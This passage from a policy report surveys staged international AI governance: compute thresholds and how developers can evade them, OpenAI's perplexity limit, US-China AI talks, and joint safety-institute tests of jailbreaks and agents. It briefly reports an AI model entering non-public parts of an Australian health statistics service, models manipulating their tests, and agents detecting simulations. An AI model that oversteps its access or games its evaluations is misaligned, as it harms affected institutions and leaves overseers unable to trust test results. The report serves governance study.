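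Belfield expected the founding members to be American allies, probably without China. He cited general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. He answered the charge of antagonism by arguing that China could regain access by complying with the agreement, whereas the existing controls simply cut it off.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would include both the United States and China and give AI safety institutes more power. The institutes would set a threshold of training compute and revise it as the technology changes. A developer above the threshold would have to let them test its model at intervals during training and submit to audits of its security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have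 to ensure that the developer paused. The rules would ideally cover military models as well.

Under the treaty, the amount of compute used determines who is examined, and the test results determine who must stop. Governments could introduce some parts of the treaty before signing it, including security audits and a requirement that cloud companies identify their large customers. Each government would remain responsible for carrying out a pause in its own territory.

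### Timetables and technical readiness

The UN-based plan sets its stages by date. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN's Global Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" in 24 months, with every member state able to take part. Governments would spend six months agreeing on an outline with six annexes, a year filling in the annexes with the scientific panel's help, and the last six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly. One annex would set up a common framework for testing frontier models. The other five would deal with false information, access to computing power, governments' own use of AI, compatible national rules and the division of labour among institutions, and none of the six would cap training.

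The simplest trigger is a date, which the Montreal Protocol used for each cut, because nobody has to prove that a condition has been met. But a date can pass before the work is done. Camelli and de Mooij wanted the July 2026 session to settle the outline, and it produced a summary by the co-chairs instead. If the plan's 24 months run from January 2026, when they published it, the final negotiation would fall between July 2027 and January 2028, after the last session for which the Dialogue has a mandate. Fixed dates also don't adjust to how fast AI improves.

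A regime could instead wait until it has the tools to check compliance. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working and arranged them in three layers for governments to build in sequence. National regulators can start with tools that already exist or soon could, such as cloud companies' billing records and identity checks on customers. Pairs of states, including rivals, would then add export controls and ways to track where chips are. A treaty among many states comes last because it needs the least mature tools, such as tamper-resistant meters built into chips to count their operations.

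These tools may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such requirements only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this period could end around 2032 on a pessimistic view, before even the fastest programme would finish, or around 2036 on an optimistic one.

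Readiness is also an easy trigger to abuse. A government that dislikes the last layer can underfund the research and then truthfully say that the tools do not work yet. How ready the tools must be also depends on how much intrusion governments will accept. Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in the data centres first and switch to remote methods later, so verification could begin as soon as the leaders wanted it, without waiting for meters inside chips.

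### Why compute thresholds wear out

Nearly every plan uses training compute somewhere, because a regulator can estimate it before a model exists. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals for international agreements and found compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take only 10²⁴ after a little over four years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. A developer could then train it within MIRI's limit. After another four years the requirement would drop to 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not need permission.

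The Council could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would also have to shrink the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. MIRI's draft therefore bans research into better training methods, a provision its drafters admit is controversial. Progress can also come in jumps that leave no time to adjust. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

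Some regulators and researchers want to raise thresholds instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Ansari cites researchers who would raise this to 10²⁶. Belfield also expected thresholds to rise, so that they would cover only a few models. A threshold meant to pick out the leading developers must rise as they spend more on training, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger must fall as algorithms improve. A single threshold therefore can't both keep the burden on industry light and keep protection from danger constant.

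Developers can also appear to stay below a threshold. Ansari describes an analysis in which someone disguises BLOOM's training, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each. A developer might also train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that falls under the limit. A model can also become more capable after training if its owner lets it use more compute on each answer.

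Frequent revision helps with some of this. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. This is much faster than amending a treaty, but it gives each of the two governments with the most to lose a veto over every lasting change.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

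In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does reflect improvements in algorithms. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

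Pachocki suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average of these token losses over a long text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

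OpenAI measures this loss on its own unpublished code, before later rounds of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. This is equivalent to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

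Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Development would stop if the developer could not understand its AI's behaviour, and restart once monitoring had improved. The proposal is more complete than most government plans, which rarely specify what would let a developer continue. OpenAI also showed some willingness to accept delays. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. But The Rupture Brief notes that the company's essays provide for no outside checks, so each developer would assess its own progress.

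Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it usually falls when a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same number of operations. The compute figure stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who preferred perplexity to compute alone for roughly this reason.

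Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. That stage now accounts for much of a model's skill. Each company also tests on different code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels.

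The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored higher on the index. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their measured loss by training or testing differently, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

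He would instead track several things, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would address the biggest weakness in OpenAI's version. But Anthropic's index, like OpenAI's loss, is the company's own measure, and using several measures gives a developer more room to argue about whether it has reached a limit. Both proposals are voluntary, so a rival in the United States or China could ignore them.

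### Capability tests and incidents

Scher and colleagues would prefer regulation to be triggered by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A trigger based on tests therefore works only after the model exists. By then someone could steal a copy, and governments would have to control the model's use as well as its training.

The tests are immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and the UK's AI safety institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues, drawing on the researcher Luca Righetti, note that a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge may not persuade a government to act. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice build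 a weapon. Righetti suggests first working out what evidence would convince officials, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help, and then designing tests to provide it.

When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers must stop if they have to show that a model is safe, but can carry on if regulators have to show that it is dangerous. The conditional treaty is ambiguous on this point. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but requires a pause when they determine that it does. An institute that could not reach either conclusion would not know whether a pause was required, and in practice this may be the most common case.

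A serious incident would remove much of that doubt. Scholefield and colleagues, like Chatham House, suspect that an agreement may require concrete harm, and they want companies to report incidents so that evidence builds up before a disaster. This is politically realistic, but incidents are a poor trigger for the most severe risks, because the later stages will never begin if nobody can recover from the first unmistakable incident. A smaller incident might lead only to a rule against repeating it, especially if governments dispute whether AI caused the harm. An incident may therefore serve best as a backup trigger for rules that governments have already drafted.

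### Halt, licences or shared standards

The plans disagree most about where the stages should lead.

| Plan | Who joins first | Who checks | What moves it on | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Both governments and a joint technical body | Political will, then progress on alignment | A halt, perhaps for decades |
| *A Narrow Path* | Individual countries | National bodies, then international ones | New institutions, then scientific progress | A 20-year halt, then controlled development |
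| Belfield | American allies | Safety institutes, then an agency | Results of the previous phase | Licensed development |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States including the United States and China | Safety institutes and accredited auditors | Compute for audits, test results for a pause | Licensed development |
| Camelli and de Mooij | All UN members | No inspectorate | Calendar | Shared standards |
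| Ansari | Single countries, then pairs of states | National regulators, then treaty inspectors | Readiness of verification | Open |
| OpenAI | Developers | Each developer | Perplexity, then a monitoring milestone | Development within shared limits |
| Kaplan | Developers | Developers, perhaps with outside evaluators | Several measures of capability | Development within shared limits |

The early stages of several plans overlap. Supporters of a halt and supporters of licensing both want governments to track chips, learn of large training runs in advance and improve their tests. They could start on these measures without agreeing on the final goal. But a chip company that might accept a registry in exchange for exporting freely has good reason to oppose one that it sees as the first step towards a ban. The final goal therefore affects the first negotiation, even if it isn't on the agenda.

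The choice between a halt and licensing depends mainly on whether regulators will soon be able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues doubt that they will, and so defend a treaty that they concede would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. If alignment turns out to be easier than they fear, the world would live with these serious drawbacks for years without needing to. Licensing avoids them only if safety tests become good enough to support a decision. If the tests stay as immature as Scholefield and colleagues describe, regulators would have to either refuse every application at the frontier, which would amount to a halt, or approve systems that they did not understand.

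## Which countries should join first?

Plans for a staged regime disagree about which countries should found it. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China, Belfield with American allies, and Camelli and de Mooij with every member of the UN. A fourth option is for middle powers to begin without the United States or China. The founders write the rules, so the choice affects what the regime will require as well as how soon it can start.

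### The United States and China first

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that a deal between them would reach almost every frontier developer, and two governments can settle a text faster than 193. The two countries hold 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to *MAD problem*, which adds that officials in Washington favour a bilateral approach. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Nur Laiq likens the present race to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories compete to make the bombs, and wants a US-China deal before wider regulation. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that Washington and Moscow competed for nuclear dominance for decades and still signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines.

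The main objection is that the U.S. and Chinese governments would not believe each other. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts this and proposes a pact meant to work despite it. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does on its own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. They would also agree on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs appear, rather than fix a speed limit for AI. Verification could be imperfect as long as it made cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

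Others doubt that arms control fits AI at all. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while rivals in AI compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. But chips can be counted, which is why many of the plans start with them.

### What the 2026 talks have produced

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major agreement or concrete cooperation in the public record of that meeting. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives an American insider's account by Chris McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy in Joe Biden's National Security Council. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls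 on chips. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that November that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda. According to AI Safety in China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, talked of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider discussion of safety.

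Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first concrete commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and promise a communication channel for incidents, but neither commitment obliges a government to limit, test or disclose anything.

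The governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing presents the talks as a possible first stage of global rule-making, and Washington does not. However, Wang's statement did not commit China to anything, so it is weak evidence of what China would sign.

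On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller agenda, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces his remarks, which leave the agreement's scope unclear. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation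 should start without a human. A missile battery that fires by itself at an incoming drone would violate the first version but probably not the other two.

In May, McGuire had called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because neither government would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Shenzhen is only weak evidence against that prediction, because an officer who takes five seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI is still involved in the decision. Both armed forces could therefore honour the principle and keep most of the advantage. Nuclear weapons may still be the easiest area in which to go further. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may have more potential there than in other areas.

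### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November still did not settle who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what either government should do after receiving one.

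One case shows how much depends on the definition. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington might reasonably think this too minor to report to Beijing, or might fear that reporting it would reveal what the model could do. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead and Washington had said nothing, Beijing could have taken the intrusion for an attack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. Australia would not have learned of the actual incident through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

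Staffing is difficult because the people who understand the models rarely have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. It lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency. Hours could pass after an alert while one office looks for another that can judge it.

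Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss encounters at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get practical value from them. The two governments could also send each other mock alerts to test whether anyone answers and whether they agree on what is serious. Trump and Xi could settle some of these arrangements when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, due in mid-December.

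### Bargain now, or build a longer lead?

McGuire thinks binding limits are out of reach for now. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (September 2026), he argues that rivals have limited important weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. Three treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, from 1979, 1991 and 2010, set the same ceilings for both sides. A 1972 agreement froze missile numbers while the Soviet Union was ahead, but did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States led. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford the arms race.

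On this view, China will refuse any limit that keeps it in second place as long as it believes it can catch up, and the United States will refuse to give up its lead. In May, McGuire estimated that lead at eight months. He favors tightening export controls until the lead reaches 18 or 24 months, so that China would prefer an early deal to a worse one later.

The historical evidence is limited because nearly all of it concerns the United States and the Soviet Union. When they banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. McGuire counts that treaty as a deal between equals despite this gap, because it restricted both sides identically and both had already collected plenty of test data. But if identical terms are enough, two countries eight months apart in AI development could also accept them.

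A large lead over rivals doesn't reliably produce a deal. In 1945 the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. As *The Path to AI Arms Control* recounts, War Secretary Henry Stimson proposed sharing it with the Soviet Union and Britain, and a committee under Dean Acheson developed a plan for an international authority that would be the only holder of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the UN in 1946, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Japan did accept a weaker position in the naval treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. It later renounced the treaty, whose limits expired at the end of 1936.

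McGuire's strategy would also take time. The lead is the number of months China needs to reach today's American level. It can therefore grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese progress stops completely. If tighter controls halved China's pace, an eight-month lead in May 2026 would grow to 18 months by January 2028 and 24 by January 2029. Until then, the world would have no binding limits, and American developers would have to keep moving fast to widen the gap.

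This is the main worry of those who want to bargain sooner. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI may soon improve itself faster than humans can oversee it, and proposed that the two governments meet the risk by exploring in September whether to slow down together. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) agrees with McGuire that China will not accept permanent second place, but concludes that the United States should offer to give up the threat of "throttling" in exchange for a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. That offer matters to Beijing because a government gains nothing by signing if the pressure will continue anyway.

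The two camps disagree less about the first stage. McGuire accepts a dialogue limited to safety, without export controls. So do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, who want a modest exchange of technical practice with no negotiated deal. From Beijing, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to biological threats. Unlike a cap on training, an incident channel and shared test methods can therefore go ahead while Washington argues about its lead.

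### A club of allies first

Belfield's plan to attract members with chips is a kind of club, an idea that the economist William Nordhaus worked out for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts emissions pays the full cost while the whole world shares the benefit, so each country prefers to leave the cutting to others. In Nordhaus's club, members adopt a common minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, the only stable coalitions without penalties did very little, while a small tariff could sustain a large coalition that made deep cuts.

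A club has to reach a certain size before a tariff on non-members gives other countries enough reason to join. Suppose joining would cost a country $10 billion a year and it exports $200 billion of goods to the club. A 3% tariff would cost it at most $6 billion, so it stays out. If more countries join and its exports to members rise to $400 billion, the tariff could cost it $12 billion, and it does better to join.

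A club for AI could start with more leverage, because a few allied countries make most of what data centres need. It could offer members advanced chips, cloud computing or early access to models that developers have not released widely. A model good at finding software flaws, for instance, would help members repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The club cannot take chips back after delivery, so they are most useful as a reward before a country joins or while it still wants new ones. A cloud company can cut off access on the day a member breaks the rules. Access to models is worth less if outsiders can download good ones, and *MAD problem* notes that Chinese developers publish the weights of most of theirs.

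The United States came close to running something like this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and gave the closest allies almost free access to chips. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before it was due to take effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better. Poland was in the middle tier despite being a NATO member, which shows how easily ranking friendly countries can offend them. The rule also set conditions for countries that wanted to buy chips but did much less to restrain frontier American AI companies, and a club that depends on American chips would find that hard to change.

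Some supporters see excluding China as an advantage. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises a paper which argues that democracies should build a commanding lead and then set the rules. The main objection is that China would write its own rules with its own partners, whom it has already begun to gather in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Each bloc would then fear that its own restraint would help the other.

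### Middle powers first

Several countries have no frontier AI developer but supply things that frontier developers cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with those chips. Such countries could act without waiting for the United States or China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would start with a few members and use trade pressure to grow until it could bring in the superpowers. Countries outside the AI race have a motive to join. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a race that many in Washington regard as winner-takes-all, with profound consequences for countries that are not in it.

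Most of these countries depend on the states they would be pressuring. The Netherlands and South Korea rely on the United States for military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. If the Dutch government withheld the machines to force a limit on American developers, Washington could retaliate in several ways at once.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the closest precedent for starting without the most powerful countries. Canada and other middle powers completed it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, but those three still have not. In 2025 and early 2026 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty still did a great deal of good, because a mine that one country destroys cannot hurt anyone, whatever other countries do. A ban on AI training runs would not work the same way,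 since a run forbidden in Canada could still go ahead in the United States.

### All UN members from the start

Under this order, no country has to accept rules that others wrote without it. A regime with few members would also leave places for AI work to move to, because developers can build data centres in many countries and anyone can copy a published model. Guterres favours a large role for the UN, as do Camelli and de Mooij. Wang Yi's call for global rules suggests a similar view, although he addressed it to Washington.

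The main objection to universal membership is that so many governments can agree only on weak rules, if they agree at all. The UN's Global Dialogue has no power to negotiate, and the General Assembly can't legally bind states on a matter like this. The Security Council can, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The American government is also openly hostile to global AI governance. Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and Stan reports that Washington asked the G20 not to govern AI. Universal membership works better for sharing information and building skills, where one reluctant member does less damage.

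### What the latecomers would get

Any small founding group leaves most of the world to accept or refuse a finished text. The resentment this causes can last for decades, as it has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. More than half a century later they still have their weapons, and the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document.

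A ceiling on training compute could create a similar divide. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, and a Brazilian or Nigerian company could never legally train one as capable. But countries without frontier developers also face the dangers of a race they did not start, and they would benefit from a halt while giving up very little. They have more reason to object to having no say over the terms than to the two leading states going first.

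Some proposals would compensate developing countries with access to AI technology, and others with money. *MAD problem* mentions a plan for the West to share its AI technology with poor countries, so that the world does not split into haves and have-nots. Guterres called at the Indian summit in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. At roughly $30,000 for an H100, the whole sum would buy about 100,000 chips, or fewer than 800 for each of some 130 developing countries, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or training. That many chips could support useful research and public services, but not a frontier developer.

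The plans are least generous in giving later members a say in decisions. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, gives them no seat on its Executive Council. The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a better model. Seven of its 14 members come from developing countries, and if it has to vote, a decision needs a majority in each half as well as two-thirds overall. An AI regime could copy this for decisions about money and access with little risk. Applying it to training limits would give later members real power over the rules, but it would also give every founder another reason to keep those limits out of the treaty.

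Compensating countries with chips has a further drawback, because inspectors would have to track every chip the regime gave away. Offering access to computing in data centres that inspectors already visit would avoid this. But the recipients would then depend on a host government that could cut off their access, and many would reasonably ask for a guarantee that it won't.

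## What have pilots of AI testing and reporting shown so far?

Governments have tried several parts of a staged regime. AI safety institutes in different countries have tested the same models, companies have filled in a common form about how they manage risk, and regulators have supervised new products before general release. The joint tests have been the most informative. In the latest, two institutes ranked three models in the same order but disagreed widely about how safe each was. A treaty that sets limits would require institutes to agree on the scores as well as the order.

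### One model, three scores

The institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

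The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise just before the opening meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that leading models already scored near the maximum on some of these benchmarks, but that the institutes wanted to learn how to test together.

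On school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The institutes exchanged code, read one another's transcripts and traced the gap to two settings: how much text the model could write before the software cut it off, and how the software picked the answer out of that text. After they matched these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

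A reading test that included unanswerable questions produced a wider gap, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. American staff spent longer on the instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two institutes gave it only basic instructions. If a treaty had required a pause for any model scoring above 80, the American score would have triggered one and the other two would not. Each institute could have defended its result, because careful prompting shows what a model can do at its best and basic prompting is closer to ordinary use.

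### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

For the Paris summit in February 2025, the network examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts, which Singapore's institute used to test two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. People fluent in each language judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks.

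The institutes also tried using another AI model to judge the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

The human reviewers also had difficulties. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's institute found that it did not describe an infringement in Canada, where the poem came out of copyright in 2016. An international test of harmful behaviour therefore needs either a shared definition of harm or separate scoring for each country.

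A second part of the exercise tested hacking skills. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members saved time compared with the 2024 exercise by agreeing on prompts and software beforehand. The first pilot had improved the second, as supporters of introducing governance in stages would hope.

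### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a database to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participating members, not including the United States. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, and every task involved fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. The stronger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one about 23%. Models in the earlier exercise, which only had to answer questions, did much better.

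These pass rates are a rough guide to safety because the institutes ran each task only once per language and model, and some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity as instructed but cautioned that people should use such exercises responsibly.

An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. On tasks about sensitive information, the weaker agent passed more often in Farsi than in English. Canadian researchers found that it often failed to use its tools properly in Farsi, so it could not finish the harmful tasks it had started. They expected both agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

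In a separate strand, the British, EU and Australian institutes gave two other models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking exercises. On the larger set of exercises, they found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Such errors make a model look less dangerous to a regulator than it is.

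The Korean and Singaporean institutes then tested three models on routine office work, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new staff (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times per model, making 660 runs in all. A run counted as fully safe if the agent met every condition for handling sensitive data.

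| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, downloadable) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, downloadable) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The institutes attribute the gaps to differences in set-up and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. They kept some of these differences on purpose to see their effect. A regulator could use such a ranking to decide which model to examine first. But it could not fairly refuse a licence to every model that was fully safe in fewer than half its runs, because model A would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea.

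Models could complete tasks correctly without handling data safely. In one of Singapore's scenarios, two models completed every task correctly but never handled the data fully safely, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the full report on the exercise.

### What the institutes have agreed on

The network completed its first guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises testers to define what they want to measure before they start, score every model by the same rules, and check AI judges against human ones. Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

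The guide leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. A regulator would need all three to decide whether a developer may release a frontier model. So after 20 months, the members have agreed in writing on only the easiest part of the job. They plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Belfield's plan for an international agency relies on joint testing to show governments what they need to standardise. The network has done that well, but it has not yet agreed on what score should count as dangerous.

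### The OECD's reporting form

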